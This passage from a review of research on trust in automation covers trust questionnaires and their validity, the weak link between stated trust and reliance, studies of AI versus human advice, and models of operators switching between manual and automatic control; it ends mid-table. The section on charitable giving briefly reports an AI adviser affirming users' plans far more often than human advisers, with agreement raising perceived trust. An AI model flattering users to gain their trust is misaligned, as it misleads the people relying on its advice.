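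The new loan system gives a better reason to use two scores. A person with low trust and low distrust may not have formed an opinion, while a person with high trust and high distrust has mixed feelings, but reversing the distrust answers and averaging them with the trust answers can give both people the same score. Scharowski and colleagues recommend reporting trust and distrust separately and never combining them. Both scores come from the same 12 answers, so this requires no extra questions and does no harm even if wording turns out to explain part of the difference between them.

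### Reliability, validity and a shorter scale

A questionnaire can have the right number of factors and still be a poor measure. *Trust in automated vehicles* describes reliability as whether a measure gives consistent results, and validity as whether the interpretation of those results is sound. Researchers usually check one kind of reliability, internal consistency, with Cronbach's alpha. For k items on the same scale of measurement, whose average correlation is r, it is roughly

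α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

A high alpha doesn't show that a scale measures only one factor. McGrath and colleagues found an alpha of 0.94 for Jian's scale, which is what twelve items with an average correlation of 0.55 would give. They concluded that the items measure a similar construct and that the scale is fit to measure trust in AI. But two groups of items with little in common can give almost the same alpha. If the five distrust items, once reversed, correlate at 0.8 with one another, the seven trust items do the same, and items from different groups correlate at only 0.3, then the average correlation is 0.53 and alpha is 0.93. Scharowski and colleagues calculated alpha separately for the trust and distrust items and found 0.94 and 0.88, so each group is consistent on its own.

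The most basic test of a trust questionnaire's validity is whether scores differ between systems that deserve different levels of trust. McGrath and colleagues had people read about a self-driving car, an assistant that helps choose a phone plan or an app for medical diagnosis. Half read about a version that performed well and half about one that performed badly. Average trust was 4.55 for the good version of the car and 2.95 for the bad one, and 4.66 and 2.66 for the medical app. A second study varied the systems' integrity, meaning whether they operated fairly and in line with the user's goals, and found differences of similar size or larger. These results, like those from the videos, show that the scale can detect large and obvious differences, but designers often need to compare two versions of a system that differ much less.

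A questionnaire has convergent validity if its scores correlate with other measures as theory predicts. McGrath and colleagues expected people with a general tendency to trust machines to give higher ratings. In the first study, this held when the system performed well, with correlations from 0.41 to 0.67, but not when it performed badly. Bad enough performance may override this tendency, as Mayer and colleagues' account of propensity would suggest. In the same study, a tendency to trust other people was almost unrelated to trust in the systems, with correlations of 0.15 or less. This fits Pearson and colleagues' finding that the link was weaker for the map than for the officer.

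Predictive validity is whether scores predict what they should, here people's intention to follow the system. In the first study, McGrath and colleagues predicted intentions from age, gender, education, both kinds of propensity and the version of the system. Adding trust scores raised the variation explained from 35% to 77% for the car and from 64% to 88% for the medical app. However, participants rated trust and intention in the same sitting, after reading the same short text, and some of the statements are close in meaning. Ratings of "I can trust the system" and "I would follow the system's recommendation" would probably correlate even if neither had much to do with what people do when something is at stake.

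The scale also has a weak item, "I am familiar with the system." Ratings of it correlated at only 0.33 to 0.39 with the rest of the scale, while ratings of "I can trust the system" correlated at 0.84 or more. Familiarity need not imply trust, since a person can know a system well because it has failed so often. In their cluster analysis, Jian and colleagues had found that "familiarity" formed its own group, but they made it an item like any other.

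Twelve items take too long to answer in experiments that repeatedly measure trust as it changes. McGrath and colleagues therefore propose a short form with only the three items on confidence in the system, its reliability and whether people can trust it. They compared the short form with the full scale in two further samples of 182 and 180 people, with about half answering each version. The short form also distinguished good systems from bad ones, and it predicted intentions about as well as the full scale.

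The short form's alpha was 0.97, which for three items implies an average correlation of about 0.92, so people answer them almost as if they were the same question. The form is also narrow. None of its items expresses distrust or mentions integrity, although scores did fall when the researchers described a system with less integrity. It would probably score the new loan system at about 2 and the old one at about 5, but it would not distinguish the old system from one that people trust equally and have no suspicions about.

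### Scales that start from theory

Other researchers begin with a theory and write or select items to match it. In 2000, Maria Madsen and Shirley Gregor published a 25-item scale on perceived reliability, technical competence, understandability, faith and personal attachment. Experienced computer users had suggested what they associated with trust in a computer, and Madsen and Gregor refined these suggestions by comparing them with existing theories.

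Eric Chancey and colleagues adapted this scale in 2017 to fit Lee and See's theory. They used the items on reliability, understandability and faith to measure trust based on performance, process and purpose, respectively. Alpha was 0.96, 0.91 and 0.93. The match is loose in places, because understanding how a system works isn't the same as believing it works in a suitable way, and a person can have faith in a system without knowing why its designers made it.

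Researchers often explain their experiments with Lee and See's theory and then measure trust with Jian's scale. That makes sense only if Jian's scale measures the same thing as scales based on the theory, such as Chancey's. *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs* (Yamani, Long and colleagues, 2024) tested this with data from 129 students in four experiments. The students used a joystick to keep a moving target in position, as in a simple flight simulator, while an imperfect alarm helped them monitor engine gauges. They rated the alarm on both scales.

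The students gave ratings several times, so the researchers used a multilevel analysis to separate differences between people from changes in each person's ratings over time. Otherwise, generous raters, who give high marks on both scales, would make the scales look more alike than they are. The analysis confirmed two factors in Jian's scale and three in Chancey's. The overall trust scores from the two scales were only weakly related.

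Most of the disagreement came from Jian's distrust items, which did not predict any of the three factors in Chancey's scale. Jian's trust items predicted all three, with small to medium effects, so the two scales would probably agree more if researchers left out the distrust items. Even so, these effects are modest for two questionnaires meant to measure the same attitude towards the same alarm.

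The choice of scale can change an experiment's conclusion. In one of the four experiments, students who handled three tasks at once reported more trust in the alarm on Jian's scale than those who handled two, but Chancey's scale showed no difference. In another, the difficulty of the joystick task affected trust on Chancey's scale but not on Jian's. Neither result shows which scale is right, because theory makes no clear prediction about how a harder joystick task should affect trust in an alarm for a different task. All four experiments also used the same simple kind of automation, so the scales might agree better for a chatbot or a car.

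TOAST, a trust test for automated systems in military and public use, is also based on theory. In samples of civilians and of people with military ties, its items formed two factors, how well people feel they understand a system and how well they think it performs. These resemble process and performance in Lee and See's theory, and neither concerns purpose. Measuring understanding separately avoids the problem with Jian's item on familiarity, because people who understand why a system is bad can score high on understanding and low on performance. Adding the two scores together would bring the problem back.

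Another distinction, from research on trust at work, is between cognitive trust, which rests on beliefs about someone's competence and reliability, and affective trust, which rests on emotional ties. Madsen and Gregor's items on personal attachment come close to measuring affective trust, but Chancey and colleagues left them out. Omitting them is reasonable for an engine alarm but may be a loss when the questionnaire is used for chatbots. People treat chatbots more like social partners, and a person who is fond of one could rely on it more than its record justifies.

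Before using a workplace scale to measure trust in automation, researchers would have to show that its cognitive and affective parts measure separate things. *The development and validation of a multidimensional organisational trust measure* tested an established scale of cognitive and affective trust on 255 people. The fit was poor by most measures, with a CFI of 0.92 and an RMSEA of 0.14. Two of the affective items seemed to belong with the cognitive ones, but moving them did not improve the fit. The distinction may be even harder to measure for trust in software than for trust between colleagues.

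## How far stated trust predicts what people do

A questionnaire can measure trust well but still predict behaviour poorly. Researchers test this by correlating people's trust scores with how often they rely on a system. The correlation, r, ranges from −1 to 1, and its square is the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for.

Patton's doctoral dissertation, *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (2023), collected correlations between trust and reliance from published experiments. The experiments measured trust by questionnaire and reliance by whether people switched the automation on or agreed with it. The correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71 and averaged 0.15, a level at which trust accounts for only about 2% of the variance in reliance. A later review, Patton and Wickens's *The relationship of trust and dependence* (2024),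 also found that the correlation across people was "quite low" on average.

Suppose a company wants to find the workers who will rely most on a new system, and picks the half with the highest trust scores. If trust and reliance have a correlation of 0.15 and bell-shaped distributions, about 55% of those workers would be in the top half for reliance, compared with 50% if the company picked at random.

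The average is rough. Half of the sample in Patton's table comes from one study, which seems to count the same people more than once. Weighting the correlations by sample size gives about 0.16 with that study and 0.10 without it. Another study gave a figure for a significant correlation but not for a non-significant one, and this omission probably raises the average. The highest value, 0.71, comes from an experiment by Muir and Moray with six participants, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.24 to 0.97. A second experiment of theirs, also with six participants, gave −0.16.

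### Differences between people and changes within a person

A low correlation across people doesn't mean that a change in someone's trust has no effect on what they do. Imagine two operators who rate their trust in an automatic controller from 1 to 7, before and after it develops a fault:

| Operator | Trust before | Use before | Trust after | Use after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 50% | 4 | 30% |
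| B | 4 | 80% | 2 | 60% |

When either operator's trust falls by two points, their use of the controller falls by 20 percentage points. Yet A trusts the controller more than B does at both times and uses it less. A may be better than B at running the plant by hand, or may give higher ratings for the same level of trust. Differences like these weaken the correlation between trust and use across people, but they cancel out when we compare the same operator at two times.

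*Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2024) provides some evidence on changes over time. Participants supervised a simulated robot that collected objects from grocery shelves, and could take over if they expected it to fail. The researchers used a statistical model to infer from each person's behaviour whether their trust was high or low at each moment. Most participants were more likely to take over when their inferred trust was low, especially when obstacles made the task harder. This result is partly guaranteed, because the researchers inferred trust from the takeovers. The inferred trust also corresponded to the trust participants reported, which is more informative. Even so, a collision could both lower someone's reported trust and make them take over next time, without the lower trust causing the takeover.

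Experimenters can also change the system and measure whether trust and reliance change together. In the studies that Patton reviewed, both consistently rose when automation became more reliable. Patton and Wickens found that greater reliability raised trust ratings twice as much as it raised reliance. The exact ratio depends on how one converts ratings and behaviour to a common scale, but a designer whose improvements raise trust by a fifth of the scale should not expect use to rise by as much.

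Trust questionnaires are more useful for ranking versions of a system by how much people will rely on them than for ranking people by how much they will rely on a system. They are a poor guide to the size of the differences in either case.

### How noise shrinks a correlation

Part of the reason for weak correlations is measurement error. If the errors in two measures are unrelated, the correlation that researchers observe is

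r_observed = r_true × √(R_trust × R_reliance)

Each R is the reliability of a measure, the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences between people. Errors in either measure bring the observed correlation closer to zero.

Suppose the true correlation is 0.50 and the questionnaire's reliability is 0.8. Behaviour also needs reliable measurement, because whether someone follows a particular piece of advice depends heavily on the case at hand. If any two decisions by the same person correlate at only 0.1, the formula for Cronbach's alpha gives the reliability of an average over several decisions:

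| Decisions recorded per person | R_reliance | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| 20 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 0.92 | 0.43 |

If the true correlation were 0.50, an experiment that recorded one decision per person would yield a correlation of about 0.14, close to Patton's average. A longer questionnaire would barely help, since even a perfect one would raise the result only to 0.16. Recording 20 decisions per person would raise it to 0.37.

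However, noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation. For noise to shrink a true correlation of 0.50 to 0.15, the product of the two reliabilities would have to be 0.09. If the questionnaire's reliability is 0.8, the behavioural measure's would have to be about 0.11, only slightly higher than that of a single decision in the example. Experiments on alarms and automatic controllers usually record many more decisions than one.

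The correlation between stated trust and reliance also shrinks when either varies little from person to person. In a typical experiment, everyone uses the same system and sees it fail at about the same rate, so trust may vary less than it would across a workforce that uses several systems. If nearly everybody follows nearly all the advice, reliance also varies little.

### Other reasons for relying

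Trust may also be only a small part of the decision. The student who used AI at 2 AM, for example, had nobody else to ask. Patton reports that Hoff and Bashir proposed that trust and reliance are less closely related when operators have little freedom to decide or can't tell how much the automation is helping them. To test whether trust affects behaviour, an experimenter therefore has to give people a workable alternative to the machine.

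Workload can have a similar effect. Someone with too many tasks may hand one to a machine because they can't do them all, whatever they think of the machine. Most of the studies that Patton cites found that people rely on automation more as tasks become harder, though some found the opposite. Only a few experiments varied workload and measured both trust and reliance, and their results conflict. In one, neither trust nor reliance changed with workload. In another, participants with more to do reported more trust and responded to more of the system's alerts, but were less willing to leave things alone when it gave no alert.

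Self-confidence also affects reliance, since a person can trust a machine and still expect to do better alone. In Patton's experiments, people used automation more when their trust in it exceeded their confidence in themselves. If self-confidence varies a lot, trust alone will predict reliance poorly.

Researchers also often ask about trust only once, at the end of a session, and compare the answer with behaviour during the whole session. If a system fails near the end, participants may report low trust even though they relied on it for an hour. In one of Patton's experiments, participants worked at four levels of difficulty but rated their trust and self-confidence only afterwards, so the ratings could not show how either affected their use of the automation at each level.

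Late ratings also make it hard to tell cause from effect. Patton cites Thomas Sheridan's 1989 suggestion that people come to trust the things they depend on because they want to be able to trust them. Trust and use could then be correlated even if people had started using the machine for some other reason. To rule this out, researchers would have to measure trust before each decision, but asking about trust might make people think about it more than they otherwise would.

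Patton suggests that eye movements may be a better behavioural sign of trust, because people who trust automation more tend to look at it less. The average correlation is −0.31, but it comes from two studies with 41 participants in total. Patton excluded a third study, in which more trusting participants looked up extra information more often, on the grounds that clicking takes more effort than glancing at a display. With that study included, the average is −0.14. Workload also complicates the measure, since busier participants in one experiment looked at the automated task less even though they trusted the automation less.

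### Investment advice from people and AI

Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes studied whether people take less advice from a source they like less. They ran three experiments with more than 1,250 people and published the results in 2026 in the *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin*. According to *Ненавидите нейросети?* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, participants first said whether they would prefer financial advice from a person or from AI, and most preferred a person. They then chose how much to invest, received advice from a randomly assigned human or AI adviser, and could change the amount. Their decisions led to real gains or losses.

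In all three experiments, AI advice changed people's investments about as much as human advice did. One experiment also measured trust. The less people trusted AI, the more readily they chose a human adviser, but low trust did not reduce the influence of AI advice once they received it.

An earlier poster, *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* (Musso and Kappes, 2023), gives more detail on two experiments with this design, probably the first two of the three. In the first, 138 participants made 32 rounds of investments, and in the second, 578 participants made 26. Participants preferred human advice only slightly, averaging 57 on a scale from 0 (strongly prefer AI) to 100 (strongly prefer a human).

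The researchers measured reliance by the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their first estimate toward the advice, as a share of the distance between the two. It averaged 0.43, so someone who first invested 40 and was advised to invest 60 would typically have settled on about 49.

Musso and Kappes suggest that choosing an adviser and taking advice involve different judgements. Someone choosing between advisers compares them with each other, so a person who rates human advice 8 out of 10 and AI advice 7 will choose the human every time. But a person who has already received AI advice compares it with their own first idea, which they might rate only 5. They then have good reason to follow the AI, even though they would have preferred the human. According to Antipov, Musso and Kappes also think that people may dislike AI for reasons that have little to do with how good a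 particular recommendation looks.

In the poster's results, however, people who strongly preferred one kind of adviser took more advice from that kind. Preferences for humans and for AI would therefore have partly cancelled out in the averages. *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* (Musso, 2024), a conference abstract on the same two experiments, reports the same pattern but concludes that preference and advice-taking are independent. The evidence supports only the weaker claim that preferences predict behaviour poorly unless they are strong.

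In the second experiment, people's stated intention to take advice from a source predicted their behaviour better than their preference did. This fits Lee and See's sequence, in which intention is one step closer to behaviour than attitude is. It also suggests that researchers who want to predict whether people will use advice should ask them whether they intend to use it, instead of which source they prefer.

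### A trusted adviser who changes nothing

In an experiment on charitable giving, people trusted AI advisers more than human ones, but again there was no clear difference in behaviour. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports the study, which had 572 participants, about a quarter of whom served as advisers. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some first discussed the decision in a live text chat with ChatGPT-5.5 or another participant, while others decided without a discussion.

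Afterwards, participants rated the AI advisers as more trustworthy than the human ones by 0.92 standard deviations. At that gap, a randomly chosen rating of an AI adviser would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of a human one about 74% of the time. Participants also found the AI more rational and its advice more convincing.

| Advice | Average donation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
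| AI | £25.8 | £21.9 to £29.7 |
| Human | £28.3 | £24.5 to £32.2 |
| None | £30.4 | £26.2 to £34.5 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, but modest effects remain possible. The £4.6 gap between AI advice and no advice has a confidence interval from about £10 less with AI to £1 more. Only 64% of people with a human adviser believed they were talking to a human, which might have weakened the comparison, but the results for trust and donations were the same among those who did believe it.

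Participants may still have relied on the advisers they trusted. When advisers suggested an amount, the average was £36.7 for AI and £35.9 for humans, so people who followed either kind of adviser perfectly would have given about the same. The AI also affirmed participants' plans in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. If someone plans to give £30, hears that £30 is generous and gives £30, the donation doesn't show whether the advice had any influence.

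Agreement may even have produced some of the trust. Participants who thought their adviser, human or AI, agreed with them more also thought the adviser was less manipulative. If agreement raises trust but gives people no reason to change their decisions, the most trusted adviser could have the least visible effect on those decisions.

A stricter test would have advisers recommend £20 more or £20 less than each participant first planned, with the direction chosen at random. If trust increases reliance, people should move further towards the AI's figure than towards a human's. Maier and colleagues' experiment shows only that one adviser can score far higher than another on a trust scale without leading people to different decisions. That still matters for anyone who uses a trust scale instead of measuring behaviour.

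### Whether people ask for advice at all

Defenders of trust scales can reply that both experiments gave people an adviser, whereas people outside the laboratory first decide whether to ask for advice. Attitudes may matter more in that decision. Musso and Kappes's results support this, since people with less trust in AI were more likely to choose a human.

The choice of whether to consult AI can have a large effect on how much people rely on it. Suppose one investor consults AI on 10% of decisions and a more trusting investor does so on 60%, and both give its advice a weight of 0.43 whenever they get it. Averaged over all decisions, the first investor gives AI advice a weight of 0.04 and the second gives it 0.26. An experiment that assigned an AI adviser to both would find no difference between them.

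Distrust doesn't reliably keep people from using AI. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* reports that half of Britons use AI every week, even though many worry about it, especially about privacy and trust. Antipov reports Kappes as saying that young people use AI more than their elders and view it more negatively. Both findings describe whole groups, so the people who worry may not be the ones who use AI. Someone can also distrust a company with their data but still expect its chatbot to answer correctly. Researchers could learn more by asking people how much they trust the answers, then recording whether those same people pay a small price to see one.

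Trust also matters when people have no choice about using a system. Patton points out that an operator who distrusts a machine but has to depend on it may find the work more stressful and keep checking the machine, which takes attention away from other tasks. A log of how often the operator used the machine would not capture these effects.

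## Switching between manual and automatic control: models of trust and self-confidence

An operator who can take over from a machine has to weigh trust in the machine against self-confidence, meaning confidence in their own ability to do the task manually. In the early 1990s, John Lee and Neville Moray began measuring both attitudes repeatedly in the same operators. This let them study how an operator's choices change as that operator's attitudes change, which a single questionnaire at the end of a session can't show.

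### The orange juice plant

Lee and Moray's participants ran a simulated plant that pasteurised orange juice. *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation* (Gao and Lee, 2006) describes a later version in which operators could set the juice pump, steam pump and heater by hand or leave them to automatic control. The operators tried to produce as much juice as possible without burning it or having to recycle it. The simulation included time lags, so they couldn't tell immediately whether a change had helped.

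Each participant completed 60 trials over three days and rated their trust from 1 to 10 after every trial (Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues, 2023, *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*). In some trials, a fault made the equipment miss its target setting. The average error was 15, 20, 30 or 35%, which Lee and Moray coded as fault sizes 1 to 4 (Raeth and Reising, 1998, *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*).

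Trust responded slowly to faults. In the dissertation that contains this research, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, Lee (1992) found that both brief and continuous faults affected trust over several trials. Lewis, Sycara and Walker (2018) note in *The Role of Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* that when faults continued, trust reached its lowest point only after six trials, then gradually recovered even though the faults had not stopped. Researchers call this slowness the inertia of trust.

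### Equations with a memory

Lee and Moray first fitted ordinary regressions, which predicted trust from the fault and the plant's performance in the same trial. Because these regressions ignored earlier trials, they predicted the same trust for an operator who had just had ten bad trials as for one who had never seen a fault before, as long as the current trial was the same.

A time-series model solves this by adding lagged terms, which are values from earlier trials. Raeth and Reising give Lee and Moray's equation with its estimated coefficients:

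trust = 0.57 × previous trust − 0.74 × fault + 0.296 × previous fault + 0.062 × performance − 0.013 × previous performance

Performance is measured from 0 to 100, and "previous" means from the trial just before. The full model also has a random term for everything else that affects trust.

If a fault of size 4 occurs in one trial and performance stays the same, trust drops by 2.96 points. In the next trial, 57% of that drop carries over, but the positive coefficient on the previous fault offsets most of this, so trust is only 0.50 points below normal. One trial later it is 0.29 below. If the fault continues instead, trust is 2.96 points below normal in the first trial, 3.46 in the second and 3.75 in the third, and it eventually settles at 4.13 below.

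The equation therefore reproduces the slow decline in trust under continuous faults, but it reproduces the later recovery only if performance improves, which could happen as operators learn to work around a fault. It is too simple in other respects. Lewis and colleagues report that small faults had hardly any effect on trust, while large ones lowered it and slowed its recovery, but the equation predicts that a fault twice as large lowers trust twice as much. It also predicts that a plant that always performed at 100 would bring trust to 11.4 on a scale that ends at 10.

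The model includes only one lag because Lee and Moray found that adding values from two or three trials ago did not improve the fit. Events before the last trial still have an effect through the previous level of trust, which they helped to determine.

The coefficients also depend on the length of a trial, which was six minutes. Raeth and Reising used them to simulate a fighter pilot's trust in 12-second steps, and they report that Lee advised using the original interval. If 57% of a drop in trust carried over every 12 seconds, only 6% would remain after one minute. For 57% to remain after six minutes, the coefficient for each 12-second step would have to be about 0.98. Raeth and Reising lengthened the model's memory by averaging over many earlier steps, but they had no pilot data to determine how long it should be.

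### Trust minus self-confidence

A second equation, published in 1994, predicts how much an operator uses the automation. In words, it is

use = φ × previous use + A × (trust − self-confidence) + individual bias + noise

Use is the share of control that the operator leaves to the automation. The coefficient φ measures how strongly current use depends on past use, and A measures how strongly it depends on the gap between trust and self-confidence. The bias is a constant for each person that represents their general leaning towards or against automation.

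In Lee's second experiment, a model of this kind accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in the use of the plant's three automatic controllers. These figures are far higher than the correlations of around 0.15 that Patton found between trust and reliance, but they measure something different. The model includes a constant for each operator, so it can account for one person using automation more than another without using trust. It also includes what the operator did in the previous trial. If people rarely switch, their previous choice alone predicts most of what they do next, and the overall percentage doesn't show how much trust and self-confidence add.

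Lee's third experiment partly answers this objection. The model again described operators' choices when the plant had different faults, and the individual biases corresponded to operators' general attitudes towards automation. The biases therefore seem to reflect something real about people, although the model estimates them from the behaviour it is supposed to explain. A fourth experiment found that operators checked automation more often when they distrusted it.

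In *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, Lee and Moray (1992) found that operators switched to manual control when faults made automatic control impossible. But when disturbances made manual control difficult, very few switched to automatic control, and some kept working by hand until the plant failed catastrophically. The effort of switching can't explain this, because engaging the automation took no more keystrokes than entering a manual command.

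One possible reason is that operators blamed the plant for their difficulties and remained confident in themselves. In the later experiment that Gao and Lee analysed, self-confidence fell only slightly when a fault affected manual control. If trust had not risen either, the gap between trust and self-confidence would have given those operators little reason to switch.

Other studies give mixed support to the idea that the difference between trust and self-confidence predicts reliance on automation. Lewis and colleagues report that this difference was the only predictor of reliance in Lewandowsky's experiments with a similar plant. But later research with automation that did more of the operator's task did not find the same pattern. A 2021 replication of Muir and Moray's simulated-plant study, *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, produced results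 inconsistent with the original. That replication leaves open whether Lee and Moray's results would replicate.

### Preferences that build up

Lee and Moray's equation predicts the share of automatic control an operator uses, but not when the operator switches between manual and automatic. To model the timing of the switch, Gao and Lee used decision field theory, which the psychologists Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend published in 1993. In this theory, a person's attention moves between the possible outcomes, and preference for one option builds until it is strong enough for the person to choose it.

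Gao and Lee illustrate the original theory with made-up payoffs. Automatic control loses 500 if the automation has a fault and earns 500 if manual control does. Manual control earns 200 if the automation has a fault and loses 200 if manual control does. Suppose an operator gives 40% of their attention to the possibility of a fault in the automation and 60% to the possibility of a fault in manual control, and values these amounts at face value. Automatic control is then worth 100 on average and manual control −40, a difference d of 140. Attention fluctuates, so the difference at moment n is d plus a random amount ε(n).

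The simplest way to build up a preference P is to add each new difference to the total:

P(n) = P(n−1) + d + ε(n)

This preference grows without limit, which may suit a choice that takes seconds but not one that an operator considers for hours. The original theory therefore lets a share s of the previous preference decay at each step:

P(n) = (1 − s)P(n−1) + d + ε(n)

The average preference now settles at d/s. Gao and Lee also multiply d by s:

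P(n) = (1 − s)P(n−1) + s·d + ε(n)

The average then settles at d, so given enough time, an operator's preference for automatic control equals its advantage over manual control.

Decision field theory describes a single choice, but an operator chooses repeatedly, and each choice affects what they see next. Gao and Lee therefore extended the theory with beliefs that change with experience. They follow Fishbein and Ajzen's sequence from belief to attitude to intention to behaviour, and give each step an equation.

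Let C be the true capability of the automation and B the operator's belief about it. When the operator can see how the automation performs, the belief moves towards the truth:

B(n) = B(n−1) + (1/b₁)(C(n−1) − B(n−1))

When the operator can't see this, the belief drifts back to its starting value:

B(n) = B(n−1) + (1/b₀)(B(0) − B(n−1))

Both b₁ and b₀ are at least 1. The value of b₁ depends on how clearly the interface shows what is going on. If b₁ is 1, the belief immediately matches the capability the operator last saw, and if b₁ is 2, each step closes half the gap. If b₁ is 100, simulated operators can barely detect gradual changes. When people have no new information, they hold on to their latest belief if b₀ is large and return to their first impression at once if b₀ is 1.

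The same two equations describe operators' beliefs about their own ability to run the plant by hand. Write B_A for the belief about the automation and B_M for the belief about manual control. Trust T and self-confidence SC are running averages of these beliefs:

T(n) = (1 − s)T(n−1) + s·B_A(n) + ε(n)

SC(n) = (1 − s)SC(n−1) + s·B_M(n) + ε(n)

Each average has its own random term, with variance σ². Preference for automatic control is the difference between the two:

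P(n) = T(n) − SC(n)

An operator using the automation switches to manual control when P falls below −θ, and an operator in manual control switches to the automation when P rises above θ. Between these thresholds, operators stay in their current mode, so two operators with the same trust and self-confidence can behave differently because they started in different modes.

### A controller that fails

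Suppose there is no noise and an operator is using an automatic controller with a capability of 1. Belief and trust also start at 1, and self-confidence stays at 0.8. The controller then develops a fault that cuts its capability to 0.4. Let s = 0.5, b₁ = 2 and θ = 0.27.

In the first step, belief falls from 1 to 0.7, halfway to 0.4. Trust becomes 0.85, the average of its old value and the new belief. Preference is 0.85 − 0.8, or 0.05, so the operator still slightly prefers the automation.

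| Step | Belief | Trust | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.70 | −0.10 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.59 | −0.21 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.51 | −0.29 |

The operator switches to manual control at the fourth step, when preference passes −0.27, though it was the better choice from the moment the fault began. The switch is late because belief lags behind the controller's capability, trust lags behind belief, and behaviour lags behind preference. Without a threshold, the operator would have switched at the second step.

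Noise makes the moment of switching vary from one operator to another. In Gao and Lee's simulations, the average result is an S-shaped (logit) curve. If x is trust minus self-confidence, the percentage chance of using automatic control is about

100 / (1 + e^(−5.13(x + 0.09)))

This gives 61% when trust and self-confidence are equal, 95% when trust is 0.5 higher, and 11% when it is 0.5 lower. Lee and Moray had found a curve of this kind in their operators' behaviour. Gao and Lee's model produces one even though each simulated operator is always fully in one mode or the other.

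### Fitting the model to operators

Gao and Lee tested the model on an experiment that Katrina See had run with the later version of the plant. Each of the 24 participants completed 38 four-minute trials over three days. On each of the second and third days, participants had six trials without faults, then ten with faults that grew larger. The faults were in automatic control on one day and in manual control on the other. Half of the participants heard continuous sounds linked to the state of the plant, while the others heard unrelated noise. The two kinds of sound and the two orders of faults made four conditions of six people each.

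The researchers simulated 100 operators over the last 28 trials and compared them with the real operators by how much of each trial they spent in automatic control. The model accounted for 74%, 77%, 77% and 79% of the variance in the four conditions.

It also reproduced changes in average ratings, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.90 for trust and 0.47 to 0.86 for self-confidence. The lowest correlation is largely due to one of the six participants in that condition, whose self-confidence collapsed as soon as a fault appeared.

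However, Gao and Lee chose the parameter values partly by searching for a good fit to the same data. The percentages therefore measure how well the model can reproduce what these operators did, and it might predict new operators less well. Setting the parameters using data from one order of faults and then predicting behaviour in the other would have been a stronger test.

Changing one parameter at a time shows which of them the data actually support. These figures are for the condition with informative sound in which manual control failed first:

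| Change to the chosen values | Variance accounted for |
|---|---|
| None | 79% |
| Belief matches capability at once (b₁ = 1) | 80% |
| Belief hardly responds to capability (b₁ = 100) | 35% |
| Trust never responds to belief (s = 0) | 38% |
| Trust keeps no memory of its past level (s = 1) | 77% |
| No noise (σ² = 0) | 48% |
| Strong noise (σ² = 1) | 65% |
| No threshold (θ = 0) | 6% |
| High threshold (θ = 0.7) | 4% |

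The data rule out operators who learn nothing but barely distinguish fast from moderate learning. Gao and Lee used a b₁ of 2 for this condition, although 1 fitted slightly better, because they did not consider the plant's interface perfectly transparent. They took the s value of 0.5 from Lee and Moray's earlier trust research. Removing memory from trust altogether worsens the fit by only two percentage points.

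One reason is that b₁ and s play nearly the same role in the model. If the operator can always see the automation, and belief and trust start out equal, a b₁ of 2 with an s of 0.25 produces exactly the same average path of trust as a b₁ of 4 with an s of 0.5. In the example of the failing controller, both give trust of 0.925 after one step and 0.831 after two. Researchers therefore can't identify the two speeds separately from average trust. They could tell them apart by asking operators what they believe about the automation as well as how much they trust it, or by studying how quickly random fluctuations in trust die away, since that rate depends only on s.

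The threshold has much stronger support. Real operators usually spent an entire trial in one mode. Without a threshold, simulated operators keep switching back and forth during a trial, and with a high one, they never leave the mode they start in. But each fault kept the same size throughout a trial, so real operators may instead have stayed in one mode because they made only one decision per trial. Letting faults begin and end mid-trial would help separate the two explanations. A threshold of the same size in both directions also can't explain by itself why Lee and Moray's operators abandoned failing automation but persisted with failing manual control.

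Gao and Lee's values for the noise and the threshold are also inconsistent, which matters to anyone rerunning the model. For the condition in the table, they give σ² as 0.1 and θ as 1.9 × √(2σ²) = 0.27, but a variance of 0.1 would make θ equal to 0.85. A threshold of 0.27 implies a variance of 0.01, and so does the high threshold, which the paper gives as 5 × √(2σ²) = 0.7. The most likely explanation is that 0.1 is the standard deviation, σ.

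Suppose an operator finds manual and automatic control equally good and s is 0.5. With a variance of 0.01, noise alone puts preference below −0.27 about 5% of the time. With a variance of 0.1, this rises to 30%, so simulated operators would often abandon the automation for no reason.

### Unused after the repair

Whether operators can see how well automation works when they are not using it matters most after a repair. Air traffic controllers can see how well a radar works even when they are not relying on it, but a photocopier user has to use the automatic sorter to find out how well it sorts. Gao and Lee call the first case mode-independent and the second mode-dependent.

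They simulated operators using two kinds of automation, one that operators could observe during manual control and one that they couldn't. Both were better than manual control except during a fault. Operators relied on the two equally until the fault ended, then returned sooner to the automation they could observe. Many of those who couldn't observe it continued with manual control because they had no way of learning that it was working again. Lee and See describe this feedback loop.

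Operators may not return to the automation after a repair, even when they can see its effect. In the run with the failing controller, restoring the capability to 1 would eventually bring preference back to its starting value of 0.2. That preference was enough to keep the operator using the automation, but it is below the threshold of 0.27 for switching back to it, so without noise the operator would never return.

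Suppose instead that self-confidence is 0.6, so the repaired controller has an advantage of 0.4. The operator is working by hand, and a severe fault has reduced belief and trust to 0.2. The starting belief was 1, and the other values are the same as before. How long the operator stays away then depends on what they can see and, if they see nothing, on b₀:

| What happens after the repair | Steps until the operator returns |
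|---|---|
| The operator sees the controller working | 5 |
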